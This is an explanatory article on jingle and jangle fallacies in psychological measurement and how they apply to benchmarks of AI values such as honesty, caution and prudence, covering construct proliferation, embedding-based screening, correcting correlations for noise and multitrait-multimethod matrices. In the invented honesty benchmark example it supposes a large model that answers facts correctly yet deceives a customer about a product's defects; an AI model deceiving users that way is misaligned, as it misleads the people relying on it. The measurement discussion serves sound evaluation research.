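# Redundant and conflated value constructs in AI value evaluation

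## What does it mean for two value names to share a construct, or for one name to cover two?

In AI evaluation, a value construct is a property that a test is meant to score, such as honesty, fairness, benevolence or caution. Researchers and AI companies have written many of these tests, mostly for large language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots, and they name each test after the property they had in mind. Value constructs are redundant when several names refer to one property, and conflated when one name refers to several. Psychologists encountered both problems long before anyone tested a chatbot, and the terms for describing them come from psychometrics, the study of how to measure mental properties.

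### Constructs, measures and benchmarks

A construct is a property that nobody can observe directly and that researchers infer from measurements. For example, a psychologist might infer anxiety from how often a person lies awake worrying and how many appointments they cancel, because anxiety would explain both. Honesty is also a construct, since an observer can record a single lie but can't directly see the standing disposition that makes lies rare. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) contrasts AI tests with rulers and weighing scales, because AI tests measure abstract constructs indirectly and no definite metric exists for those constructs.

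A measure is a procedure that gives a score meant to reflect a construct. Its smallest part is an item, which is one question, statement or prompt. For example, a personality questionnaire might ask respondents to rate how far they agree with the item "I enjoy thinking about things". *Semantic embeddings reveal and address taxonomic incommensurability in psychological measurement* (Wulff and Mata, 2025) sets out the usual terms: two or more related items make a scale, several scales make an inventory, and the label is the name of the construct that the items supposedly capture. In AI, the usual measure is a benchmark, which consists of a dataset of prompts and a rule for scoring the answers. The same thousand medical questions would make a different measure if the rule rewarded advice to see a doctor instead of correct answers.

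Labels deserve suspicion because psychological constructs have their roots in everyday language, as *Psychology's Questionable Research Fundamentals (QRFs)* points out, whereas the natural sciences define their technical concepts and apply them by strict rules. Psychologists often connect a construct to something observable by defining one in terms of the other, a practice called "measurement by fiat". A label therefore records what whoever created a measure decided to call it, and it takes evidence to settle whether that decision was right.

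Psychometricians sort that evidence into reliability and validity. Reliability is how consistent a measure's scores are across items, repetitions or raters. Validity is how well the evidence supports reading the score as a reflection of the construct. Shoe size would be a highly reliable measure of honesty, because repeated measurements would agree, but it would have no validity. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in the evaluation of language models, makes the same point about benchmarks, which can return the same score every time and still leave out much of their construct.

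The survey also breaks validity into several questions: whether the tasks cover the relevant domain, whether the scores support claims about later behaviour or behaviour once a model is in use, and whether the scores relate to other scores as expected. The last question matters most in disputes over value names. It covers both convergent validity, which is evidence that different measures of one construct agree, and discriminant validity, which is evidence that researchers can tell measures of different constructs apart.

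### What psychologists mean by a value

Steinert's *Psychology and Value* (2023) explains that most psychologists distinguish "value" in the singular from "values" in the plural. The singular is a quality of an object, as when a painting has value. The plural refers to the broad motivational goals and guiding principles that people hold. Shalom Schwartz's *Basic Human Values* defines values as desirable goals that hold across situations, vary in importance, and serve as guiding principles in people's lives, a definition that much later work has adopted. Schwartz also describes values as beliefs strongly tied to emotion and as standards for judging actions, policies, events and people. People also rank their values, so two neighbours may both care about success and kindness and differ only in which they put first when a promotion would hurt a friend.

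Attitudes, personality traits, preferences and capabilities are easy to mistake for values. An attitude usually concerns something specific, such as a particular tax or politician, and Schwartz uses this specificity to distinguish attitudes and norms from values, which are abstract. A personality trait describes how someone tends to think, feel and act, whereas a value is something the person considers important, so a man may value punctuality and still be habitually late. A preference is narrower still. It is a liking for one option over another, such as tea over coffee, and it may express a value or only taste. A capability is what someone can do when they try. Knowing which drugs interact badly is a capability, whereas wanting patients to recover is a value.

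AI evaluation uses the word "value" more loosely than Schwartz does. "Honesty" and "caution" read most naturally as traits, and a benchmark that scores what a model does comes closer to measuring a trait than a value in Schwartz's sense, whatever its title. If the prompts are difficult, the score also depends on capability. A single score labeled as a value can therefore mix two or three of value, trait and capability, and readers can't tell from the name how much each contributes.

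### Jingle and jangle

The jingle fallacy is the assumption that two measures capture the same construct because they share a name, and the jangle fallacy is the assumption that they capture different constructs because their names differ. *Detecting jingle and jangle fallacies by identifying consistencies and variabilities* (Hanfstingl, Oberleiter and colleagues, 2024) traces the jingle fallacy to Edward Thorndike's *An Introduction to the Theory of Mental and Social Measurements* (1904). Truman Kelley added the jangle fallacy in *Interpretation of Educational Measurements* (1927), with "intelligence" and "achievement" as his example of two terms for one phenomenon. According to the paper, both men blamed a loose connection between psychological theory and the procedures that studies used to put it into practice. Some later authors call the same problem the "déjà-variable" phenomenon.

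Definitions of the two fallacies vary slightly. For Hanfstingl and colleagues, a jingle occurs whenever distinct phenomena share a label. Hartman (2026), in *Beyond redundancy*, defines the jingle fallacy as the mistaken assumption that someone makes because of the label. The second definition is more useful, because two benchmarks can both be called "honesty" without causing harm if everyone who uses them reads the scoring rules, and problems start only when someone treats one as a substitute for the other.

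Personality questionnaires supply an example of each. Wulff and Mata (2025), in *Escaping the Jingle-Jangle Jungle*, describe two measures that are both called "orderliness". One has the item "I do unexpected things" and the other "I can never find anything". A person can be spontaneous without being disorganized, so a reader who treats the two scores as interchangeable commits the jingle fallacy. Their jangle example is "grit" and "conscientiousness", both represented by the statement "I finish whatever I begin". Someone who fills in both forms answers the same question twice, so high scores on both don't show two separate traits.

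The same errors could arise with AI. Suppose a company buys one benchmark for "caution" and another for "prudence". An item in the caution set describes a user who wants to mix two cleaning products, and the model gets a point if it warns of fumes before it answers. An item in the prudence set describes a user who plans to combine two household cleaners, and the scoring rule is the same. Hundreds of other items in the two sets match in the same way. Anyone who reports the two scores as separate findings about the model commits the jangle fallacy.

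Suppose the company also has two benchmarks for "honesty". One asks factual questions, such as the boiling point of ethanol, and counts correct answers. The other gives the model a document listing a product's defects, has a customer ask about them, and checks whether the model denies what the document states. A small model with patchy knowledge can fail the factual test without ever denying a defect, and a large model can answer every factual question correctly but still deceive the customer. Treating the two scores as measurements of the same thing would be a jingle fallacy. Real benchmarks also use different criteria for honesty.

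*Science fallacies in the Jingle Jangle Jungle* (2020), a post on the science-humour site Improbable Research, quotes the psychologist Jack Block as saying that the jingle suggests agreement that does not exist and the jangle produces useless redundancy. A hospital misled by the jingle may pick a chatbot for its honesty score and get one that knows many facts but that nobody has checked for deception. A developer who trains a model to raise the sum of its caution and prudence scores unintentionally gives one property double weight.

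Avoiding one fallacy can produce the other, a trade-off Wulff and Mata describe in their article on semantic embeddings. If a researcher gives one broad label to a whole group of related scales, no two similar scales in the group will have different names (a jangle), but some fairly distant ones will share a name (a jingle). Splitting the group under two labels makes each label more uniform but gives different names to similar scales near the boundary. The length of a list of value names is therefore poor evidence of its quality, since a long list is prone to jangles and a short one to jingles.

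Hartman argues that psychologists have attended more to one side of this trade-off, redundancy, than to the other, conflation. Standard statistical tools work on scores, so they are good at showing that two measures overlap but much worse at showing that one word is being used with two meanings. He thinks this has led psychologists to treat every surplus name as clutter, which rewards merging constructs over clarifying them and can erase useful distinctions. He writes about organisational psychology, which has many terms for liking one's job, but the argument applies to any field that counts its constructs by their labels.

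### Three levels of sameness

The statement that two value names "are really the same" can mean any of the following, and each meaning requires its own kind of evidence.

1. **Sameness of meaning.** Two names, definitions or items mean the same thing to competent readers. The evidence is text, and the claim is true or false before anyone has taken a test.
2. **Sameness of scores.** Across a stated group of people or models, two measures rank and space the members alike, apart from the differences that imperfect reliability would produce. The evidence is data, and the claim covers only that group and those two measures.
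3. **Sameness of property.** One feature of the person or model underlies both scores, so that nothing could change what the one measure is meant to capture and leave the other's target as it was. No one observes this directly. Researchers infer it from meanings, from scores and, where they can manage it, from experiments that alter the feature and record what moves.

Strictly speaking, two value names share a construct when they name the same property. One name covers two constructs when measures that carry the name measure different properties. It is a fallacy to infer from labels alone that two properties are the same or different. Labels are even weaker evidence than meanings, since two authors can define one word in incompatible ways.

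Two names can differ in meaning but refer to the same object or property. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus, but astronomers had to learn this by observation because the meanings of the names don't reveal it. Wulff and Mata also warn that similar meaning does not guarantee identity. In their example, a person's own report of feeling stressed and their level of the stress hormone cortisol are close in meaning, but psychologists have theoretical reasons to distinguish subjective experience from bodily state.

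Scores can mislead just as badly. Height and vocabulary are different properties, but among children aged five to fifteen, the taller ones tend to know more words because both increase with age. In a class of ten-year-olds, most of the correlation disappears, so a claim about scores has to specify the group it covers. If a set of language models ranges from very weak to very strong, almost any two tests that reward competence will agree across the set, but that agreement may vanish among models of equal strength. Conversely, two sound measures of one property will appear unrelated if one of them is very noisy, or if every model gets nearly full marks and leaves no differences to compare.

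Similar meanings and similar scores are not independent evidence of a shared construct. *What are we really measuring?*, a critique of psychological questionnaires, argues that the wording of items can shape the pattern of scores by itself. Items with similar vocabulary get similar answers and so appear to measure one property, while items with different vocabularies can split into two groups even when a single psychological process produces the answers. A shared format or scoring procedure can create the same false agreement, which psychometricians call a method effect. Software that compares the meanings of items has a related limit. It detects patterns in language use, as Hartman notes, and its output is best treated as a hypothesis about which constructs coincide.

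Sameness also comes in degrees, since two constructs can share a large component while each keeps something of its own. *Extending Lawson and Robins' (2021) guideline* (Blötner, 2025) builds on a procedure for judging how severe a suspected jingle or jangle is, which presupposes such degrees.

The items in the invented benchmarks for caution and prudence mean nearly the same thing, so the two scores would almost certainly agree, and the company could safely drop one benchmark. That agreement wouldn't show that caution and prudence are one property. In ordinary speech, prudence includes planning ahead and sometimes taking a small risk now to avoid a larger one later, and no item in the prudence benchmark tests either. The measures are redundant, but we won't know whether the constructs are too until somebody writes a test of prudence that a merely timid model would fail.

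## What has psychology learned from its own surplus of constructs?

Psychologists have named constructs freely for more than a century, and for about thirty years the American Psychological Association (APA) has kept databases that let researchers count them. The counts show how large the surplus is but not which constructs overlap. To find overlap, psychologists have relied on correlations between scores and, more recently, on software that compares the wording of questionnaires.

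### Counting constructs and measures

In *A Fragmented Field*, Anvari, Alsalti and colleagues (2025) combined two APA databases: PsycTests, which catalogues measures and the constructs behind them, and PsycInfo, which records which measures each published study used. They found more than 38,000 constructs and 43,000 measures, according to a review by Wulff and Mata. The measures date from 1993 onwards, an average of roughly 1,400 new ones a year. Davies and Pickett, two behavioural-science advisers in New Zealand's public service, report that 53% of the measures have never appeared outside the paper that introduced them. There are barely more measures than constructs, so many constructs probably have only one measure, and nobody can check that measure against another of the same construct.

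In *Psychological measures aren't toothbrushes*, Elson, Hussey and colleagues (2023) found seven measures that researchers had used more than 10,000 times each, including the Beck Depression Inventory and the Rosenberg self-esteem scale. Almost all the widely used tests come from clinical psychology. Different tests often share a name. PsycTests lists 15 called "job satisfaction scale" and 11 called "self-efficacy scale".

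Fragmentation, in this research, means how evenly researchers spread their use over the available measures. One index of it is the Hill-Shannon diversity,

D = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ),

where pᵢ is measure i's share of all recorded uses. D is the number of equally popular measures that would give the same spread. Two measures with half the uses each give D = 2, whereas a 90–10 split gives about 1.4. The online supplement to *A fragmented field* puts personality and social psychology at 919, work psychology at 671, health and clinical psychology at 499, educational and developmental psychology at 429, and cognitive psychology at 132. Bowling, Sessa and colleagues (2026), in *Read my lips*, an appeal to work psychologists to stop inventing constructs, state instead that work psychology has been the most fragmented of the five for over twenty years. They may be relying on an index that adjusts for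 the size of each field, which D does not do.

Researchers have not settled on a few standard measures over time, either. Elson and colleagues described the level of fragmentation in 2023 as fairly constant, but two years later Anvari and colleagues, who include all four of them, found it rising. The 2023 analysis found the same pattern when it counted each original measure and its translations and revised editions as one. None of these figures is a count of duplicates. It is possible, though implausible, that 43,000 measures capture 38,000 different properties, and showing that two constructs coincide requires closer work on those particular constructs.

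### Grit and job attitudes

Grit is a well-known example of a construct suspected of being redundant. The psychologist Angela Duckworth popularised the term, which NPR's *MacArthur 'Genius' Angela Duckworth Responds To A New Critique Of Grit* (2016) explains as the ability to pick a goal and stick with it. Psychologists presented grit as highly predictive of success and as distinct from conscientiousness, the broad trait of being organised, dependable and hard-working. They also presented it as a higher-order trait, one that unites several narrower traits.

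*Much ado about grit* (Credé et al., 2017) is a meta-analysis of 584 effect sizes from 88 independent samples, with 66,807 people. Grit correlated only moderately with performance but strongly with conscientiousness, which suggests a jangle, where two names refer to much the same trait. The data also did not confirm grit's higher-order structure, so the word "grit" may cover narrower traits that don't belong together, which would be closer to a jingle.

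Evidence from the wording of questionnaire items fits both suspicions. Yanitski and Westbury (2026), in *semanticfa*, describe a preliminary study in which Huang and colleagues used software to sort items by meaning. The software grouped the items for perseverance of effort, one part of grit, with the conscientiousness items. Anyone who wants to retire grit would therefore have to examine its parts separately. Perseverance would also correlate strongly with conscientiousness if it were a component of it, as leg length is a component of height, and a component can be worth measuring by itself.

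The definitions of job attitudes are easier to tell apart. Job satisfaction is how much people like their work, and organisational commitment is their attachment to their employer. A nurse can love nursing without feeling attached to the hospital. Le, Schmidt and colleagues (2010), in *The problem of empirical redundancy of constructs in organizational research*, tested whether this difference appears in scores. They surveyed 292 employees on two occasions to separate lasting attitudes from passing moods, since someone in a bad mood may rate everything low that day. After correcting for measurement error, they concluded that the two constructs may be empirically indistinguishable, even though the conceptual distinction is well established.

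This result comes from one sample of 292 people, so it may not hold in every workplace. The same employees also supplied the scores through questionnaires, so some of the agreement may be the method effect that Bowling and colleagues warn about in self-reports.

Employee engagement raises a similar doubt. *Job attitudes and employee engagement* (2010), a meta-analysis, found a correlation of .77 between typical measures of engagement and a general factor that runs through job attitudes, and calls the measures "essentially redundant" with that factor. The two share about 59% of their variance (.77 squared). The correlation alone doesn't show whether the other 41% is all noise, which would make engagement a duplicate, or partly specific to engagement, which would make it closely related but distinct. The paper also describes engagement as highly useful in practice, so it evidently doesn't treat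 redundant scores as enough reason to drop the term.

The pattern also appears outside work, in research on couples. *Predicting relationship quality with itself?* (2026) examined 34 common relationship measures and found that a single general factor captured most of the variance. As the title suggests, researchers who use one of these measures to predict another may be measuring the same thing twice.

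### How software finds candidate duplicates

Le and colleagues needed hundreds of people to examine one pair of constructs. A collection of 459 scales contains 105,111 pairs, too many to study one by one. Text embeddings make a first screening possible. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model produces for a piece of text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists.

Wulff and Mata applied the method to the International Personality Item Pool, a public collection that then held 4,452 items, 459 scales and 277 distinct construct labels.

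1. They trained an existing language model further on 200,000 pairs of personality items and used it to turn every item in the pool into a list of 768 numbers.
2. They averaged the lists of each scale's items to get one list per scale. They also ran each label through the model, which gave items, scales and labels positions in a single space.
3. They computed the cosine similarity for every pair of scales and every pair of labels. For two lists a and b, this is a·b / (‖a‖‖b‖). It equals 1 when the lists point in the same direction and is close to 0 when they have little in common.
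4. They flagged the pairs in which label and content disagreed. Similar labels on dissimilar scales made a candidate jingle fallacy, and dissimilar labels on similar scales made a candidate jangle fallacy.

Flagging requires cut-offs for "similar" and "dissimilar". Wulff and Mata set them with a rule they describe as arbitrary but principled, which assumes that the pool contains between 5 and 100 real constructs. If there were 5 constructs of equal size, about one pair in five would belong to the same construct, so they treated the least similar 80% of pairs as different. If there were 100 such constructs, about one pair in a hundred would, so they treated the most similar 1% as identical. The resulting cut-offs were cosines of .37 and .64 for scales, and .25 and .50 for labels.

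It produced 504 candidates, of which 340 were jingles and 164 were jangles. Other cut-offs change the total, but the ratio of jingles to jangles stays similar. The names in the pool are much better than random. If labels had nothing to do with content, these cut-offs would flag about 0.8% of all pairs as jingles and another 0.8% as jangles, or roughly 840 of each.

Only 5.9% of the 340 candidate jingles, about 20 pairs, involve the same construct in different inventories. Most involve near-synonyms, such as a "friendliness" scale and an "amiability" scale, one of which is largely about irritability and the other about sociability. Few of the 340 would count as jingles under the strict definition, which requires a shared name.

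The two scales in a jangle share an average of 3.8 items. For example, a "conscientiousness" scale and an "organization" scale share seven, including "follow a schedule". A search for identical sentences would find such cases, so the embeddings matter more for the 82 candidates that share three items or fewer. One of these pairs "happiness" with "forcefulness", and the items in both scales are about how confident or doubtful people feel about themselves.

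Wulff and Mata then used an algorithm to regroup the scales and reassign the labels. One solution needed only 68 labels and left 228 candidate fallacies, down from 504 (which this part of the article gives as 540). Some of the improvement results from the method itself, because the algorithm matched labels to scales using the same kind of similarity used to count the fallacies.

### What wording cannot show

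Similar wording only partly predicts similar answers. On data not used to train the model, Wulff and Mata's predictions correlated .63 with the observed strength of the relations between scales, leaving about 60% of the variation unexplained. In *Language Models Accurately Infer Correlations Between Psychological Items and Scales From Text* (2025), Hommel and Arslan did better with a model they trained to predict such correlations. Yanitski and Westbury give its results as .84 for whole scales and .59 for single items, after adjusting for sampling error.

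How well similarity of meaning predicts the correlations between items also depends on the subject of the questionnaire. According to the same review, Arnulf and colleagues found in 2014 that it explained 47% to 79% of the variance in those correlations in surveys of organisational behaviour. In a personality inventory, the same early methods explained almost none. The organisational result casts some doubt on the findings on job attitudes, since some of the agreement between satisfaction and commitment could come from items with similar meanings.

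Embeddings have a more basic difficulty with opposites. Many scales include reverse-worded items, for which agreement indicates less of the construct. One such item for extraversion is "I don't talk a lot". People who agree with it tend to disagree with "I am the life of the party", so the raw answers correlate negatively. Embeddings largely miss this negative relationship because the two sentences are about the same topic. In one of Hommel and Arslan's examples, a widely used model gave "I am the life of the party" a similarity of .35 with its opposite, "I keep in the background", and .32 with the compatible "I make friends easily".

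Yanitski and Westbury measured the problem with a response-free factor analysis. Ordinary factor analysis starts from correlations between people's answers and looks for a few dimensions that would account for them. Yanitski and Westbury used similarities between embeddings instead, so they needed no respondents. They tried this on a 50-item questionnaire for the Big Five, the five broad traits in the most widely accepted model of personality, and compared the result with the answers of 874,434 people.

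The wording reproduced part of the human structure. On an index where 1 means an identical pattern, the match with the human factors ranged from .92 for openness to .52 for agreeableness. Two of the five factors mixed extraversion items with agreeableness items. Items with closer meanings tended to get more similar answers (r = .46). But the average similarity was .58 for opposite items from the same trait and .57 for items from different traits, so the similarities could not distinguish these two kinds of pairs.

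Obvious repairs don't work well. One is to multiply the embedding of each reverse-worded item by −1, just as psychologists reverse the answers. But an embedding also encodes the topic and many features that all sentences share, and multiplication flips those too, so the result points away from the whole topic instead of towards the opposite claim. In Yanitski and Westbury's data, the change did not improve agreement with people's raw answers. Training a model to recognise contradictions helps somewhat, but Hommel and Arslan's model still predicted positive correlations for 67% of item pairs, when the true share was 59%.

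A candidate jangle may therefore be a pair of opposites. Wulff and Mata checked their similarities against the absolute values of correlations, so this kind of error would not have lowered the agreement they found. The labels that appear most often among their jangle candidates are "neuroticism" and "emotional stability", which psychologists usually treat as two ends of one dimension. The same screening of a list of AI values might report "deference" and "independence" as duplicates.

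Plisiecki (2026), in *Psychological Constructs in Shared Semantic Space*, gets the missing sign from people's answers. For each of the 300 items in a Big Five questionnaire, he calculated how strongly the answers of 307,313 people correlated with their score on a trait. Reverse-worded items get negative values. He then fitted a linear model that predicts these values from the embeddings of the items' words:

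y = α + β·x + ε,

where y is an item's correlation with the trait, x is its embedding and ε is the error. The coefficients β form a direction in the embedding space, which he calls a semantic gradient, and each trait gets its own. Because all the gradients lie in one space, a researcher can compare traits and emotions from studies that had no participants in common.

Some of the directions made sense, such as neuroticism, which pointed towards unpleasant and agitated language. The model for agreeableness was not statistically significant, probably because its items mix warmth with other people's suffering. The low end of extraversion was full of adverbs such as "efficiently" and "smoothly", which Plisiecki treats as an accident of the embeddings' training text. The embeddings are also insensitive to negation. He concludes that the method captures the language researchers use to measure a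 construct, not the construct in isolation.

Comparing wording can also miss connections that exist in people. Yanitski and Westbury describe a study of 145 psychiatric symptom items by Kojima and colleagues, in which insomnia and physical symptoms formed one factor in patients' answers but not in the text. The descriptions have little in common, but the symptoms occur together, perhaps for bodily reasons. A comparison of definitions might also miss the link between job satisfaction and commitment, because their definitions are clearly different.

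### Why researchers keep adding constructs

Elson and colleagues take their title from a joke that psychologists treat measures like toothbrushes, because no self-respecting person wants to use someone else's. They blame this on researchers promoting their own brands and on a literature so large and scattered that earlier measures are hard to find. Earlier work is hardest to find across disciplines. Bowling and colleagues cite a review that found at least 14 constructs under the heading "social class", a topic that sociologists, political scientists and psychologists all study.

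Career incentives also encourage researchers to introduce new constructs. A paper that introduces one may attract thousands of citations, which help the researcher get promoted and raise the journal's prestige. Bowling and colleagues give Duckworth's original grit paper as one example. Researchers who show that an established construct is redundant can expect less reward, because prestigious journals rarely publish replications and the finding may offend colleagues who have built their work on the construct.

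Much of the duplication happens in good faith. Around 2000, separate teams introduced "abusive supervision", "workplace incivility" and "social undermining", and they may not have known of one another's work. Noisy measures can also make a new construct look more distinct from existing ones than it is.

Experts also draw distinctions that respondents don't. Questionnaires on transformational leadership ask whether a supervisor considers the moral consequences of decisions, those on servant leadership ask whether the supervisor holds employees to high ethical standards, and those on ethical leadership ask whether the supervisor sets an ethical example. Bowling and colleagues suspect that most workers answer all three questions from one general impression of whether the boss behaves ethically.

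### The dispute over harm

Bowling and colleagues say the proliferation of constructs is usually bad but occasionally good. They say it can be useful early in a field's history. Before psychologists agreed on the Big Five, they had separate constructs for "dependability", "will to achieve", "prudence" and "self-control", all of which were later absorbed into conscientiousness. The duplicates helped researchers identify the broader trait. New constructs can also direct attention to something older ones missed. Work on ostracism, for example, led researchers to take seriously the harm of simply ignoring a colleague.

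Bowling and colleagues complain that the sorting often never happens. Measures of abusive supervision, bullying, incivility, ostracism and social undermining all contain items about social isolation. Bullying, incivility and interpersonal conflict have similar correlations with job satisfaction and well-being. Reviewers documented the overlap in 2011 and 2015, but the constructs are still in use. Bowling and colleagues argue that such duplication makes findings hard to combine and drives employers to consultants, whose advice is clearer but based on weaker evidence. They want a moratorium on new constructs in work psychology until journals demand proper evidence that each one is distinct.

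Iliescu, Greiff and colleagues (2024) defend much of the growth in the number of psychological measures in *Proliferation of measures contributes to advancing psychological science*, a reply to guidelines from Elson and colleagues that would make researchers justify new or altered measures. A questionnaire that works for adults in one country may need different wording for children or for speakers of another language. Competing theories of one construct, such as psychopathy, may each need a measure. Researchers also need alternative measures to check whether a result depends on one questionnaire. Their best example is intelligence. Psychologists have built many tests of general mental ability, and the agreement among those tests is strong evidence that they measure something in common.

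The two sides are partly discussing different things. Iliescu and colleagues defend having many *measures*, whereas Bowling and colleagues object to having many *constructs*. Dozens of intelligence tests do little harm if everyone reads them as tests of intelligence. They would do more harm if each had introduced its own construct, with a separate literature and no comparison with the others. The psychopathy example supports the defence less well, because using one label for several theories can easily lead to the jingle fallacy.

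Iliescu and colleagues disagree with Bowling and colleagues about whether psychology corrects itself. Iliescu's group expects most new measures to disappear quickly or serve narrow purposes, while a few win wide use. The 53% of measures that nobody reused fit this account well. Rising fragmentation fits it less well, because use should become more concentrated as good measures displace bad ones. But a growing number of specialised purposes could hide that concentration. For constructs rather than measures, the record on workplace aggression favours Bowling and colleagues, because more than a decade after the first of those reviews, researchers still have not run the studies that would show which distinctions to keep.

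## How can one test whether two measures are distinct?

The missing studies of workplace aggression would have to show whether the scores from two questionnaires reflect one construct or two. Psychologists call this a question of discriminant validity, but they use the term in more than one sense. Rönkkö and Cho (2022), in *An Updated Guideline for Assessing Discriminant Validity*, reviewed 393 articles that used multi-item questionnaires, nearly all of them from two leading journals of management and applied psychology. Most authors who mentioned discriminant validity did not define it. Those who did meant either that a measure captures only its own construct or that two constructs can be distinguished in the data. None of the articles treated distinctness as a matter of degree.

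Rönkkö and Cho offer their own definition of discriminant validity. Two measures intended for different constructs have it if their correlation, corrected for measurement error, is low enough to regard them as measuring different constructs. Calculating the corrected correlation takes only a line of arithmetic, but Rönkkö and Cho deliberately leave "low enough" open to judgment.

### Correcting a correlation for noise

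Suppose a set of language models takes one benchmark for caution and another for prudence, and the two sets of scores correlate .72. That figure is probably too low. Every score contains some luck, and luck on one benchmark has nothing to do with luck on the other, so noise drags the correlation towards zero. Traub, in *Classical Test Theory in Historical Perspective*, credits Charles Spearman with the remedy, which dates from 1904:

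corrected r = r / √(R₁ × R₂),

where r is the observed correlation and R₁ and R₂ are the reliabilities of the two measures, on a scale from 0 to 1. With reliabilities of .80 and .81, the observed .72 becomes .72 / √(.80 × .81), or about .89. Before the correction the benchmarks seemed to share about half their variance. After it, they share about 80%.

Measurement error can make even fully redundant measures look distinct. In one of Rönkkö and Cho's simulations, two three-item scales measured constructs that correlated perfectly, but the items were so weak that the observed correlation averaged only .41. Correcting for measurement error can also change which of two pairs looks more distinct. In one study Rönkkö and Cho cite, self-esteem and optimism had an observed correlation of .72, while in the meta-analysis of grit by Credé and colleagues, grit and conscientiousness had an observed correlation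 of .66. After correction, the correlation is .83 for self-esteem and optimism and .84 for grit and conscientiousness.

The corrected correlation depends on which reliability goes into the formula. Most researchers use Cronbach's alpha, which reflects how strongly the items of one measure correlate with each other. For k items with an average correlation of r̄, the standardised version is k·r̄ / (1 + (k − 1)·r̄), so ten items with an average correlation of .30 give .81. A benchmark developer might instead run each benchmark twice and correlate the two runs. If the models answer almost identically each time, both reliabilities might be .95, and the same observed correlation of .72 rises only to .76. This retest method ignores the chance involved in choosing the prompts, which is reasonable for a claim about these exact prompts, but a claim about caution and prudence in general should count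 that chance as error.

Alpha also assumes that every item reflects the construct equally strongly. When the items differ a lot, alpha comes out too low and the formula overcorrects. Rönkkö and Cho simulated scales with one strong, one moderate and one weak item. A true correlation of .90 came out as .99, and a true correlation of 1 came out as 1.10, which is impossible. McDonald's omega, a reliability coefficient that allows items to differ in strength, recovered the true correlations on average.

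Small samples can also push a corrected correlation above 1. In *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients*, Schumacker advises reporting such a result as 1.0. He also relays warnings from an earlier review that corrected correlations do not suit significance tests and do not make up for imprecise measurement. But they can help researchers tell whether a correlation is low because of noise or because the measures have little in common.

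The formula's main weakness is that it assumes the errors in the two measures are unrelated. If the same judge model scored both benchmarks and gave long answers higher scores, models that write long answers would gain on both. This would raise the observed correlation for reasons unrelated to caution or prudence, and the correction would magnify that increase.

### Crossing values with methods

In 1920 Edward Thorndike found that ratings of teachers' intelligence correlated .63 with ratings of their voices. He thought this was unreasonably high. It was probably due to a halo effect, in which a rater's general impression of someone affects every rating. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, concluded that every test combines a trait with a method, and that a single correlation cannot separate the two. They proposed measuring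 at least two traits, each with at least two methods, and comparing all the correlations.

As an invented example, suppose researchers measure honesty and caution in language models, first with multiple-choice questions and then with conversations that human raters score. The four sets of scores give this matrix, with reliabilities in brackets:

| | Honesty, choice | Caution, choice | Honesty, conversation | Caution, conversation |
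|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Honesty, choice** | (.85) | | | |
| **Caution, choice** | .40 | (.82) | | |
| **Honesty, conversation** | .60 | .25 | (.80) | |
| **Caution, conversation** | .22 | .55 | .45 | (.78) |

Campbell and Fiske set four criteria:

1. Scores for the same value should agree across methods. The correlations are .60 for honesty and .55 for caution, which is evidence of convergent validity.
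2. That agreement should be stronger than the correlations between different values measured by different methods. These are .25 and .22, so the matrix passes.
3. It should also be stronger than the correlations between different values measured by the same method. These are .40 and .45, so the matrix passes again, though by less.
4. The pattern of correlations among the values should be the same whichever methods are involved. Two values have only one correlation between them, so this check needs at least three. If honesty is closer to fairness than to caution in the multiple-choice questions, it should be closer to fairness in the conversations too.

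The matrix also allows a rough estimate of the method effect. Honesty and caution correlate at about .42 when they are measured by the same method and about .24 when they are not, so sharing a method adds nearly .2 to the correlation.

Real matrices often do much worse. One of the earliest, from a 1934 study by Kelley and Krey, includes schoolchildren's courtesy and honesty, each measured by peer ratings and by a word-association test. The peer ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated .74 with each other. The two measures of courtesy correlated only .13, and the two measures of honesty only .12. Honesty ratings even correlated slightly more with the word-association measure of courtesy (.14) than with that of honesty. Campbell and Fiske saw strong method effects and "almost total invalidity".

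Noise explains only part of this failure. The word-association scores were very unreliable (.28 for courtesy and .38 for honesty), but correcting for this raises the correlations across methods to only .27 and .22. The same correction raises the correlation between the two ratings from .74 to .91. That could mean courtesy and honesty are a single trait, but it could equally reflect how much the children liked each other, and the ratings alone can't show which.

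The distinction between trait and method in a test is not always obvious. Campbell and Fiske discuss a 1936 study in which R. L. Thorndike compared a test of social intelligence with a test of general mental alertness, both with subtests on memory, comprehension and vocabulary. The three social subtests correlated only .23 to .31 with each other, no higher than their correlations with the matching general subtests (.31 to .48). Social intelligence therefore failed as a separate trait, a clear example of the jangle fallacy. But Campbell and Fiske also rearranged the same numbers, treating memory, comprehension and vocabulary as the traits and social or abstract content as the method. In this arrangement, comprehension and vocabulary showed some validity, though memory did not. AI researchers would have to make similar choices. A habit of refusing requests would be an unwanted method effect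 in a test of fairness, but it might be part of the trait that a test of caution is meant to measure.

*Coordinates of Capability* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) suggests several procedures that could serve as methods for language models, such as paraphrasing the prompts, assigning the model a persona, extending the conversation or switching languages. However, its proposed matrix assigns each of these to a single trait. Paraphrasing, for example, appears only under instability. Campbell and Fiske's comparisons need every trait measured by every method, because otherwise nobody can tell how much of the agreement between two traits comes from measuring them by the same method.

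Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, describe further weaknesses of the original approach. It uses observed correlations, which contain measurement error, and it has no formal test of whether one correlation exceeds another. Later models estimate trait and method effects separately, but the best-known of these often fails to produce a solution, or gives impossible ones such as negative variances, even on data simulated to fit it. As a compromise, Marsh and colleagues suggest using several items for each combination of trait and method, estimating the correlations with measurement error removed, and then testing whether the average correlation for the same trait is higher than the other averages. Their demonstration crossed five constructs, such as interest and enjoyment, with five school subjects, using data from 18,047 people.

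### A matrix for simulated personas

Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations*, applied Campbell and Fiske's criteria to language models that play particular people. Developers use these simulated users to train and test chatbots, so they need to know whether a simulated user that describes itself as assertive also acts that way. The study covers assertiveness, respectfulness, productiveness, emotional volatility, intellectual curiosity and creative imagination. These six are personality traits rather than values in Schwartz's sense.

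Each simulated person went through three procedures. It rated itself on an 18-item questionnaire five times, with the items in a different order each time. It chose among courses of action in 30 everyday situations, where every option had a score fixed in advance. It also gave open-ended answers to 18 prompts, which a separate language model scored. The main dataset had 75 well-known people, 40 of them fictional. Four language models played each person from five kinds of description, ranging from just the person's name to an explicit list of their traits.

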